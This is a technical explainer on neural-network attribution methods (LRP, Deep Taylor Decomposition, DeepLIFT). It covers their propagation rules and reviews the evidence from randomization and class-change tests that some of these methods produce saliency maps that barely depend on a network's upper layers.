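# Why relevance propagation can ignore the network it explains: convergence and sensitivity problems of LRP, Deep Taylor Decomposition and DeepLIFT

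## How relevance propagation assigns scores to inputs

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), Deep Taylor Decomposition (DTD) and DeepLIFT are methods for explaining a single output of a neural network. They start with the output, such as the score an image classifier gives to the class "cat", and pass it backwards through the layers until each input feature has a share of it. For an image, the features are pixels, and the shares can be shown as a picture called a saliency map. Researchers have used saliency maps to look for evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, for example. A saliency map is useful only insofar as it depends on what the network computes, but in *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found that the maps from most of the propagation methods they tested hardly depend on the network's upper layers.

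LRP, Deep Taylor Decomposition and DeepLIFT are attribution methods, which give each input feature a score for its part in a network's output. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that all such methods depend on assumptions. Someone has to choose, for example, what to compare the input with or which quantity the backward pass should preserve. The second choice matters most in LRP.

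### ReLU networks and their gradients

The networks in question alternate two operations. A layer multiplies the activations from the layer below by a matrix of learned weights, then replaces every negative result by zero. This cut-off has the name ReLU, for rectified linear unit. With $h_0 = x$ for the input and $W_l$ for the weights of layer $l$,

$$h_l = [W_l h_{l-1}]^+, \qquad [t]^+ = \max(0, t).$$

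The last layer usually has no cut-off and outputs one number per class, called the logit. Many networks also add a constant, the bias, to each neuron before the cut-off. The bias is equivalent to the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. Convolutions, the sliding filters of image networks, are also matrix multiplications, so the same formulas apply to them.

Around almost any input such a network is simply a linear function. As long as the same neurons stay active, each ReLU either passes its value on unchanged or outputs zero, and layer $l$ acts as the matrix $M_l W_l$, where $M_l$ is diagonal with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. A connected set of inputs on which the network has one constant gradient is a linear region. The gradient of the logit $f_c$ is a product of layer matrices:

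$$\nabla_x f_c = W_1^\top M_1 \; W_2^\top M_2 \cdots W_n^\top v_c,$$

where $v_c$ has a 1 for class $c$ and zeros elsewhere. Read from right to left, this is a backward pass: start at the class and multiply by one layer's matrix after another. LRP keeps the backward pass and changes the matrices.

The simplest saliency maps show the size of the gradient at each pixel. But a gradient measures how the output reacts to a tiny change in an input, not how much that input contributed to the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a linear model for the capital that two investments will yield in ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is (1.05, 10) whatever the sums invested. If an investor puts 1,000 into the first investment and 10 into the second, the first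 yields 1,050 and the second 100. Each of these figures is the derivative multiplied by the value of its feature. The method that scores features this way is called gradient × input, and it gives feature $i$ the score $x_i \,\partial f/\partial x_i$.

Multiplying the gradient by the input does not remove two problems that arise in deep networks, noise and saturation. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, describe gradient maps as visually noisy and liable to mark irrelevant features. They illustrate saturation with a network that has a single ReLU, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$, the gradient and gradient × input are both zero, even though changing $x$ to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

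### Three proposals from 2015 to 2017

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) aimed to write a classifier's output as a sum of pixel scores, which they called relevance. Positive scores mark evidence for the class and negative scores mark evidence against it. They defined the method as a set of constraints rather than an algorithm, the main one being that total relevance must stay the same from layer to layer. They acknowledged that many procedures satisfy these constraints and that some of them make no sense. One of their examples divides the output among the features according to the absolute size of their contributions, so every feature gets the sign of the prediction and none can count as evidence against it.

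That left open which rule to use. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015; journal version 2017) called the existing choice mainly heuristic and tried to derive the rules instead. Deep Taylor Decomposition (DTD) treats the relevance of each neuron as a function of the neurons below and approximates it by a first-order Taylor expansion around a root point, a nearby point where the function is zero. The resulting rules resemble those of LRP, but with the free parameters fixed. Besides a correct total, the paper required every pixel score to be zero or positive, which amounts to assuming that the image holds no evidence against the class.

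Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) developed DeepLIFT, in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, mainly to address saturation and the jumps that gradients make where a ReLU switches on. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, such as a black image, and distributes the difference in output over the differences in input. In the saturated network above, with 0 as the reference, $x = 2$ receives the full difference of 1. In an earlier version of the work, *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) trained a network on artificial DNA sequences whose positive class required two patterns to appear together. Gradient × input missed one of the patterns and DeepLIFT marked both, which is some evidence that the change matters in practice.

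### The propagation rules and their matrices

A propagation rule is the formula by which relevance passes from one layer to the layer below. Let $a_j$ be the activation of neuron $j$ in the lower layer and $w_{jk}$ its weight to neuron $k$ in the upper one. The product $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ is the contribution of $j$ to $k$. Every rule discussed here has the form

$$R_j = \sum_k P_{jk} R_k ,$$

where $R_k$ is the relevance that neuron $k$ already holds and $P_{jk}$ is the fraction of it that goes to $j$. The numbers $P_{jk}$ make up the propagation matrix of the layer, with one column for each upper neuron. The matrix depends on the input, because the activations do.

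LRP-0, the first rule in Bach and colleagues' paper and LRP-z in some later ones, shares relevance in proportion to the signed contributions:

$$P_{jk} = \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_i z_{ik}} .$$

The denominator can come close to zero when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 2 and −1.99 produce fractions of 200 and −199. LRP-ε adds a small constant to keep the denominator away from zero. With $s_k = \sum_i z_{ik}$,

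$$P_{jk} = \frac{z_{jk}}{s_k + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(s_k)} .$$

Bach and colleagues noticed that this leaks: some relevance vanishes into the constant at each layer, and all of it does if $\varepsilon$ is very large. Their second remedy was to treat the two signs separately. Writing $z^+$ for the positive part of a contribution and $z^-$ for the negative part, LRP-αβ is

$$P_{jk} = \alpha \frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_i z_{ik}^+} \;-\; \beta \frac{z_{jk}^-}{\sum_i z_{ik}^-}, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1 .$$

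(The 2015 paper uses a plus sign and the condition $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so its β is the negative of today's usual β.) With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the second term disappears and only positive contributions count. This is the z+ rule, which DTD also yields for any layer whose inputs are ReLU outputs.

LRP-γ came later, in an overview by Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It keeps negative contributions but strengthens the positive ones by a factor γ:

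$$P_{jk} = \frac{a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_i a_i (w_{ik} + \gamma w_{ik}^+)} .$$

The LRP-γ rule equals LRP-0 at $\gamma = 0$ and approaches the z+ rule as $\gamma$ grows without limit. Julia-XAI's library documentation, *LRP Rule Overview*, gives 0.25 as the default $\gamma$ and lists the rule among those for lower layers. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) also describes it as suited to the convolutions near the input. Sarpong and Commey instead assign it to the upper layers.

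Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, define a relevance-conserving method as one in which every column of the matrix sums to 1. LRP-0, LRP-γ and the z+ rule satisfy this because each divides the contributions by their total. For LRP-αβ the column sum is $\alpha - \beta = 1$, provided the neuron has contributions of both signs. For LRP-ε the sum is $|s_k| / (|s_k| + \varepsilon)$, a little under 1. Under the z+ rule the entries are also non-negative, so each lies between 0 and 1. The other rules allow negative entries, so individual entries can exceed 1 even when the column sums to 1.

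Conservation follows in one line. If each column sums to 1, then

$$\sum_j R_j = \sum_k \Big( \sum_j P_{jk} \Big) R_k = \sum_k R_k ,$$

and since the process starts with the output itself, the scores of the input features add up to $f(x)$. Sarpong and Commey list this as an axiom of layer-wise conservation, and point out that it implies completeness, the requirement that the scores account for the whole of what one is explaining.

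Biases can prevent relevance from being conserved between layers. If the denominator includes the bias $b_k$, the layer below receives the neuron's relevance multiplied by $1 - b_k/z_k$, where $z_k$ is the total including the bias. A neuron with contributions summing to 3 and a bias of −1 therefore passes down 1.5 times its own relevance. Leaving the bias out of the denominator restores conservation, as does using a network without biases. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) mentions both options.

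Conservation is a weak requirement, though. Montavon and colleagues observed in the DTD paper that spreading the output evenly over all pixels, or assigning all of it to the first pixel, would also give the right total with no negative scores. Any information a map gives about the network must therefore come from how the rule divides the relevance.

### One neuron, several answers

A single neuron with weights (1, −1) and input (2, 1) receives contributions of 2 and −1 and outputs 1. It is the only upper neuron, so the propagation matrix has a single column. The relevance to distribute is 1.

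| Rule | Relevance of the two inputs | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (2, −1) | 1 |
| LRP-ε with ε = 0.25 | (1.6, −0.8) | 0.8 |
| LRP-αβ with α = 2, β = 1 | (2, −1) | 1 |
| LRP-γ with γ = 0.25 | (1.67, −0.67) | 1 |
| LRP-γ with γ = 10 | (1.05, −0.05) | 1 |
| z+ rule | (1, 0) | 1 |

LRP-0 assigns 2 to the first input and −1 to the second, which are their exact contributions to the output of this linear neuron. LRP-αβ gives the same scores only because of the numbers chosen. If the second input were 0.5, the output would be 1.5, and LRP-0 would give (2, −0.5) while LRP-αβ would give (3, −1.5). The z+ rule assigns nothing to the second input, although setting that input to zero would double the output. Under this rule, the negative weight affects the total relevance but not how it is divided. If the second weight changes from −1 to −0.5, the output rises to 1.5, but the inputs' shares of the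 relevance are still (1, 0).

### Why LRP-0 is gradient × input

In a ReLU network without biases, LRP-0 and gradient × input give the same scores. Shrikumar et al. (2016) and Kindermans et al. (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, both proved this. The proof goes down the network one layer at a time.

Suppose that at some layer the relevance of each neuron equals its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to it, $R_k = a_k g_k$ with $g_k = \partial f / \partial a_k$. At the top this is true, because the relevance there is the output and the derivative of the output with respect to itself is 1. For an active neuron without a bias, the denominator in LRP-0 is the sum of its contributions, and this sum is just its activation $a_k$. Hence

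$$R_j = \sum_{k \text{ active}} \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{a_k}\, a_k g_k = a_j \sum_{k \text{ active}} w_{jk}\, g_k = a_j g_j ,$$

where the last step is the chain rule. Inactive neurons drop out on both sides: they contribute nothing to the layer above and so receive no relevance, and the ReLU blocks their gradient. Repeat the step down to the input and the score of feature $i$ is $x_i \,\partial f/\partial x_i$.

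The same cancellation occurs in matrix form. If $D_l$ is the diagonal matrix of the activations at layer $l$, the propagation matrix of LRP-0, restricted to active neurons, is $D_{l-1} W_l^\top D_l^{-1}$. In the product over all layers, each $D_l^{-1}$ cancels with the $D_l$ in the next matrix. This leaves the product of weights and masks that makes up the gradient, multiplied elementwise by the input. For the single neuron above, the gradient is (1, −1) and the input is (2, 1), so the relevance scores are (2, −1).

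The z+ rule has no such cancellation, as a two-layer network shows. Suppose two non-negative pixels feed the hidden neurons $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, and the output is $h_1 - h_2$. The output always equals $x_1$, so the second pixel has no influence on it. For the input (2, 1), the hidden activations are 3 and 1 and the output is 2. LRP-0 sends relevance 3 to $h_1$ and −1 to $h_2$. The first splits into (2, 1) and the second into (0, −1), so the pixels receive (2, 0) in total. The z+ rule gives no relevance to $h_2$ and sends the whole 2 to $h_1$. The pixels then receive (1.33, 0.67), so a third of the relevance goes to the pixel with no influence. Sarpong and Commey state more generally that some LRP rules can assign nonzero relevance to a feature on which the function does not depend, even though relevance is conserved.

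In networks with biases, whether the pixel scores still equal gradient × input depends on how the propagation rule treats the biases. Kindermans and colleagues treat them as a constant input neuron, which is equivalent to including them in the denominators, as Shrikumar's group does. Each denominator then still equals the activation, and the pixel scores still equal gradient × input, but they no longer add up to the output because the biases receive the rest of the relevance. If the rule leaves the biases out of the denominators, the pixel scores add up to the output but no longer equal gradient × input.

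Ancona and colleagues extended the result beyond ReLUs. They showed that LRP-ε is equivalent to gradient × input with the derivative of each nonlinearity replaced by the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU, this ratio is the same as the derivative, 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not. A sigmoid outputs one half at zero input, so its ratio becomes huge near zero, and they found that the attributions concentrated on a few features. They also proved that the simpler version of DeepLIFT coincides with LRP-ε when the reference is zero, the network has no biases, and the nonlinearities map zero to zero.

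For a ReLU network, LRP-0 therefore has no advantage over gradient × input and has the same problems with noise. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* makes the same point about LRP-γ at $\gamma = 0$. People use LRP for its cleaner maps, but these come from the rules that favour positive contributions, which no longer follow the gradient.

### Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation

Two older methods also alter the backward pass and share some of the failures. Deconvolution, by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, sends a signal back through the transposed weights and sets it to zero at a ReLU whenever the arriving signal is negative, regardless of whether the ReLU was active in the forward pass. Guided Backpropagation, by Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues, sets the signal to zero if it is negative or if the ReLU was inactive. In effect, it computes the gradient but discards every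 negative value that arrives at a ReLU, so unlike LRP, it is not a plain product of matrices.

### Two senses of "convergence"

The literature on these methods uses "convergence" for two unrelated things. Sixt and colleagues use it for something that happens to a product of propagation matrices as the number of layers grows: the product approaches a matrix of rank 1, which maps every vector onto one direction. A small example with columns that sum to 1 is

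$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.7 \\ 0.3 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} p \\ q \end{pmatrix} = (p + q) \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 \\ 0.3 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The lower neurons receive relevance in the ratio 7 to 3, whatever relevance $p$ and $q$ the upper neurons hold. This unwanted effect is called rank-1 convergence. Saliency maps are usually rescaled before anyone looks at them, so a change in $p + q$ alters at most the sign of the map.

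Binder and colleagues use "convergence" in the statistical sense, meaning that an average approaches its expected value as the number of samples grows. Here the average is taken over maps computed for $m$ randomly altered copies of an image, with added noise or shifted colours. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so using four times as many copies halves it. This convergence is the purpose of averaging. The z+ rule shows both kinds of convergence, so it is important to specify which one is meant.

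## Experiments that randomize the network or change the explained class

In the small examples above, we can work out by hand what score each input should get, but this is impossible for a network with millions of weights. Researchers can still test whether a saliency map changes when they alter the network or explain a different class. This is a weaker test, but several propagation methods fail it.

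### Replacing learned weights from the top down

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced the parameter randomization test, which computes a map for a trained network, replaces learned weights with random ones, and computes the map again for the same image. The cascading version randomizes one layer or block at a time, from the output layer down, until the whole network is random. The independent version randomizes only one layer. A network with random upper layers can no longer classify, so a map that explains the classification should change near the start of the cascade.

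They randomized their largest network, Inception v3, in 17 steps. It was trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The others were small networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothes (Fashion MNIST). They compared maps by the rank correlation of the pixel scores, with and without their signs. For the photographs, they also compared edge directions and measured structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical.

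The plain gradient passed the randomization test, as did Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, failed because Adebayo and colleagues saw no change in either method's maps, however much of the network they randomized.

Gradient × input gave mixed results, as did Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the actual one. The bird in one photograph stayed recognizable after many blocks had been randomized, and the absolute scores stayed correlated with the original ones. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The upper layers evidently affect these scores, but someone looking at the picture might not notice, because both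 methods multiply by the input. Multiplying the same image by two different sets of random numbers gives similar-looking results, since most of the visible structure comes from the image. The effect is strongest for digits, where the background is zero and stays zero whatever the gradient.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test Deep Taylor Decomposition or any LRP rule directly. Their mixed result still applies to LRP-0, because LRP-0 equals gradient × input in a ReLU network without biases. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) included an early test of LRP on VGG-16, an older image classifier with 16 layers of weights. An LRP map of a bird still showed the bird's structure after several blocks had been randomized. This alone proves little, because gradient × input also leaves such an outline.

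In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images instead of randomizing the weights, and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has learned no real relation between images and labels, so it does no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still assigned positive scores to most of a digit, so an analyst who saw only that map would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

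Some of these maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. A network with one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a final sum shows how this can happen. For a given filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions around it are active. In a uniform area the same positions are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern of active positions changes and so does the gradient, so the map shows edges almost regardless of the filter's learned weights.

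The randomization test can only rule methods out. A map that stays the same when the upper layers become random contains no information about those layers, so it cannot help find errors in them. A map that changes might still be wrong. The result can also depend on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation both had a high SSIM, but Adebayo and colleagues passed Grad-CAM and failed Guided Backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the result also depends on the task and the data.

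### Asking about a different class

Sixt and colleagues applied the randomization test to LRP, Deep Taylor Decomposition, DeepLIFT and several related methods. They also explained a random class instead of the true one, which changes the starting point of the backward pass but leaves every weight and activation the same. If the map does not change, the method suffers from class insensitivity, meaning that it gives the user the same map for every class.

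The experiments used three networks. The smallest had four convolutional and two dense (fully connected) layers and classified the tiny images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The other two, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, were ImageNet classifiers. VGG-16 ends in three dense layers, while ResNet-50 has a single dense layer and shortcut connections that carry activations past groups of layers. All results came from 200 validation images.

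Changing the explained class split the methods into two groups. In the failing group, the SSIM between the maps for the two classes was very close to 1. This group included the z+ rule (and with it Deep Taylor Decomposition), LRP-αβ with the common setting α = 2, β = 1, and PatternAttribution, which uses statistics of the training data. For the remaining methods, which included LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, the SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8. Both maps come from the same photograph, and its structure alone can make them alike, so the gap between the groups is more informative than the absolute values.

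One example on VGG-16 compares two maps produced with the z+ rule for the same image, one explaining the logit for "Persian cat" and the other the logit for "King Charles spaniel". After both maps were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of their difference (the sum of its absolute values) was 0.000371, too small for a viewer to tell the maps apart.

Randomizing the weights produced the same two groups on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. On VGG-16, the failing group's maps kept an SSIM close to 1 even when the cascade had reached the convolutional layers. Under the z+ rule, every pixel score has the sign of the output, so a random last layer can turn the map from red to blue by making the output negative, without changing the map's shape. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared the original map with both the new map and an inverted copy of it, and kept the higher SSIM. This makes a finding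 of similarity more likely, but it seems fair because a change of sign over the whole map carries no information about which pixels matter.

Among the methods with a modified backward pass, only DeepLIFT passed. LRP-0 passed too, but they count it as a gradient method.

Their results also correct those in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their maps for Guided Backpropagation looked different, and they confirmed a bug in the older code that had kept the maps of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical even when the cascade reached the early layers. The claim that these maps never change is therefore too strong. But the main finding holds, because with working code the map of Guided Backpropagation still does not change when the last layer of VGG-16 is randomized.

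Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, argue that maps for different classes look alike because an image classifier runs the same feature detectors for every class, and only the final linear layer combines them differently. Shared features may well account for some of the similarity, but not for an SSIM near 1, because the maps of LRP-0 and DeepLIFT come from the same networks and do change with the class. Shared features also do not explain the randomization results, where some of the feature detectors were themselves random. And a user who wants to know why the network predicts "cat" rather than "dog" needs to know how the final layer weights the features, which two identical maps cannot show.

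### Why the fault went unnoticed

It is easy to blame the network for an odd-looking map, because there is no correct map to compare it with. The standard datasets also make class insensitivity hard to notice. Sixt and colleagues point out that MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have only one class of object per image. A map that marks the most conspicuous object will therefore look right for the true class, and there is little reason to ask about another class. Tests that check whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the labelled object are not much stricter. Arras and colleagues note that a baseline that always picks the centre of the image does well on them.

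Sixt and colleagues think a map that ignores the upper layers might still be adequate for explaining predictions of Alzheimer's disease, because the disease affects the whole brain and local low-level features are enough to predict it. But the map would not show a doctor how the network combined those features.

Sixt and colleagues list six papers from 2017 to 2019 that had already reported class insensitivity, but these mostly proposed ways to make the maps more specific to a class and did not find the cause. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) note in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that some of the reports came from the developers of Deep Taylor Decomposition. They cite a 2018 review in which Montavon, Samek and Müller write that using fewer dense layers keeps the relevance connected to the predicted concept. In effect, this means choosing the network to suit the explanation method.

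### A benchmark on which the z+ rule does well

CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras and colleagues, seems to contradict these findings. It builds on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with questions about them. Each scene contains 3 to 10 simple solids, and a simple question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", concerns just one of them. The program that draws a scene also records which pixels belong to which object, so a relevance map can be checked against a ground truth, which is rarely possible. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions and 100,000 complex ones.

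Two measures compare the map with the target object. Mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that falls on the object. For rank accuracy, if the object covers $K$ pixels, one takes the $K$ highest-scoring pixels of the map and finds what fraction of them lie on the object. The model was a Relation Network, a design for questions about how objects relate to each other, and it answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. These are the averages over the simple questions it got right:

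| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP (z+ rule, with a separate rule for the pixels) | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| z+ rule in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

This order nearly reverses the results of the randomization test. Grad-CAM, which passed, comes last, and Guided Backpropagation, which failed, ranks above the gradient. Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on these same questions, so the figures are best cases for all methods alike. They also checked the assumption that the evidence lies on the target object by looking at colour questions alone, since an object's colour can be seen only on the object itself. On these questions, the mass accuracy of LRP was 0.87, close to the overall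 figure.

To explain how a method that ignores the upper layers could find the right object so reliably, Arras and colleagues suggested that the problem might only become serious in networks with a very large number of layers, whereas theirs had 12. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments, because Sixt and colleagues had already measured the underlying effect in their six-layer network.

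Sixt and Landgraf tested whether relevance maps change when the explained answer or the question changes. They trained a Relation Network that reached 93.47% accuracy on CLEVR, compared with 93.3% for the one in the benchmark study. They compared 1,000 maps that the z+ rule produced for the correct answer with maps for two altered cases. In the first, they explained a wrong answer from the same category, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", and in the second, they kept the answer but replaced the question.

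Changing the answer left the map visually the same, while changing the question moved the relevance to other parts of the scene. The maps were very similar in both cases by mean absolute difference, but changing the question caused roughly ten times as many pixels to change by nearly the full range from 0 to 1 as changing the answer did.

### How the question reaches the image features

The architecture of the Relation Network explains this. Its convolutional layers turn the image into an 8 × 8 grid of feature vectors, each with 24 numbers. A separate LSTM processes the question word by word and turns it into another vector, the question embedding. The network then forms all 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of grid positions, attaches the question embedding to each pair, and sends every triple through the same dense layers. It therefore combines the question with the image features directly after the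 convolutions, well before the layer that produces the answer.

Training adjusts the image features and the question embedding together, so they come to match. According to Sixt and Landgraf, they match better at positions relevant to the question, so those positions receive more relevance. This is consistent with the z+ rule, which distributes relevance in shares that depend on the activations.

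Suppose, as an extreme case, that a question about the sphere left active only the triples whose grid positions both lie on the sphere. Inactive neurons receive no relevance, so all of the relevance would pass through the sphere's triples, and the map would mark the sphere for every answer, "metal" or "rubber", right or wrong. A new question changes the activations and therefore the propagation matrices, while a new answer changes only the vector that the matrices multiply.

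A high score on CLEVR-XAI is thus good evidence that a map highlights the object the question is about. This is useful, and plain gradients do it much less well, but it does not show that the map explains the answer. Sixt and Landgraf point out that the z+ map would stay the same if someone fine-tuned the final layers for a new task or altered the model to answer "sphere" instead of "cube".

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

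A recent variant of LRP also does well at localization. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, split a trained ReLU network into two networks with only non-negative weights, so that the difference between their outputs is the original output. They then apply a version of LRP, called SplitLRP, to the pair. SplitLRP scored 0.87 on a test of whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the labelled object, while LRP-γ scored at most 0.68. It also scored best of the methods compared on VGG-16 for stability under small changes to the input. Neither test measures whether the maps depend on the upper layers. A map that ignores part of the network may even be more stable, because fewer parts of the network can affect it.

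VGG-16 dates from 2014, and many newer image models are vision transformers, which treat an image as a sequence of patches. Researchers now routinely use randomization to check new explanation methods for these models. Cascading randomization destroyed the explanation maps in *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) and strongly changed those in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Both papers tested their own methods, not LRP, so their results do not show whether LRP has the same fault on transformers.

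*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes a version of the randomization test that randomizes ten layers picked at random and measures how much correlation the maps lose. This version is poorly suited to detecting class insensitivity, because the ten layers will usually include some lower ones, and new weights there can change even a map that ignores every layer above them.

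*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes LRP-αβ as a probability distribution over paths that run from the output back to the pixels. A pixel's score is the combined weight of all paths that end there, with some counted as positive and others as negative. Under cascading randomization, the distribution of paths changed even where the saliency maps stayed similar. So the learned weights do affect the backward calculation, but much of their effect can disappear when the paths are summed at each pixel, and a saliency map shows only these sums.

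## What randomization tests can and cannot show

The parameter randomization test gives each method a similarity score, and researchers have used these scores to rank methods and discard those whose maps change least. Binder, Weber and colleagues argue against such rankings in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). They have a stake in these rankings, because most of them also worked on the 2015 paper that introduced LRP, which ranks poorly. But they support their argument with proofs and experiments that others can check.

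### The gap between randomization and occlusion

An occlusion test covers the highest-scoring regions of an image and measures how far the model's output falls. If a map marks the pixels the prediction depends on, the output should fall quickly. Binder and colleagues made a blurred copy of each image, then took the 30 regions with the highest average scores and replaced them one by one with the matching patches from the copy. They ran this test on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, using the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images.

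Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants did substantially better in the occlusion test than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. Under top-down randomization, Guided Backpropagation and LRP did worse than the gradient methods. This reversal surprised Binder and colleagues, who see both tests as gradual randomization, of the input in occlusion and of the model in top-down randomization. They looked for the explanation in the randomization test.

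### Noise lowers the similarity score

For two patches $A$ and $B$ at the same position in two maps, SSIM contains the product

$$\frac{2 m_A m_B + c_1}{m_A^2 + m_B^2 + c_1} \cdot \frac{2 v_{AB} + c_2}{v_A + v_B + c_2},$$

where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the means of the patches, $v_A$ and $v_B$ their variances, and $v_{AB}$ their covariance. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small. The left factor is never larger than 1 in absolute value, because $2ab \le a^2 + b^2$. If the covariance is zero, SSIM is therefore at most $c_2 / (v_A + v_B + c_2)$. For scores between 0 and 1, the usual $c_2$ is 0.0009, so two patches with a variance of 0.04 each have an SSIM of at most 0.011.

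Binder and colleagues proved that, among random maps with given patch means and non-negative covariance, zero covariance minimizes the expected SSIM. Pure noise has zero covariance, so a map made by a random number generator would get close to the best possible score while containing no information about the model. They proved similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between rescaled maps.

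In deep ReLU networks, gradients vary so much from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise. A low similarity could mean that a gradient map depends on the randomized layers, or just that it is noisy. The squared differences suggest that noise partly explains the low similarity. Two unrelated maps with zero mean would have a squared difference of 2 after rescaling, and the gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to this value.

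Noise can make a method look better than it is, but it cannot explain why another method's maps hardly change. Results from Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, help estimate how much noise matters. They randomized networks from the bottom up and, before comparing maps, averaged each one over 50 noisy copies of the image, which removes much of the noise in the map. Averaging strongly raised the SSIM of gradient methods but barely changed that of the z+ rule and Guided Backpropagation. The largest difference between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise removed by averaging accounts for only about a tenth of it.

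### What survives when the upper layers are random

The other arguments concern the network itself. Write it as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ contains the lower layers with their learned weights and $g$ contains the randomized upper layers. If $\phi$ does not depend on a pixel, neither does $f$, whatever the weights in $g$. A faithful map should give that pixel no relevance before or after randomization, so even a perfect method would produce maps that agree on such pixels.

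Binder and colleagues illustrated this on VGG-16 by keeping the network up to layer 12, randomizing the rest, and computing maps with a mixture of LRP rules. With each of five random seeds, much of the spatial structure survived, such as the outline of a fish and the flagstick on a golf course, while the surface of a lake and the grass still received low relevance. A map that explained only the activations at layer 12 already showed low relevance in the same uniform areas. The argument is convincing for pixels that the lower layers discard, but it does not establish how a map should divide relevance among the remaining pixels, which is where the upper layers matter.

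Skip connections, the shortcuts in a ResNet, preserve more than blank areas. If one randomizes a convolution that has a shortcut around it, the activations on the shortcut stay the same. With the layers above treated as approximately linear, the output becomes

$$\hat f(x; \theta) = A(x; \theta) + B(x),$$

where only $A$ depends on the randomized weights $\theta$. If a method explains a sum by adding the explanations of its terms, the part of the map that belongs to $B$ should not change. On ResNet-34, Binder and colleagues randomized one convolution near the output. The logits of the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with their old values, and the LRP map barely changed. Only the relevance that had passed through the randomized convolution changed much. In this case the map was right to stay similar, because the output did.

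This defence works for single layers inside the network, but a cascade begins with the classification layer, which no skip connection bypasses. Hedström and colleagues found that randomizing that layer alone reduced accuracy to chance on both VGG-16 and ResNet-18. The z+ maps also barely change on VGG-16, which has no skip connections.

A third argument applies to all ReLU networks. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two sets of non-negative activations, $X_L$ and $X_S$, and every activation in $X_L$ is at least $K$ times as large as every one in $X_S$. Let $C_L$ and $C_S$ be the summed contributions of the two sets. If the weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero, both sums are normal with mean zero, and their ratio $C_S/C_L$ has a Cauchy distribution with scale

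$$\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{x \in X_S} x^2}{\sum_{x \in X_L} x^2}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\frac{|X_S|}{|X_L|}} .$$

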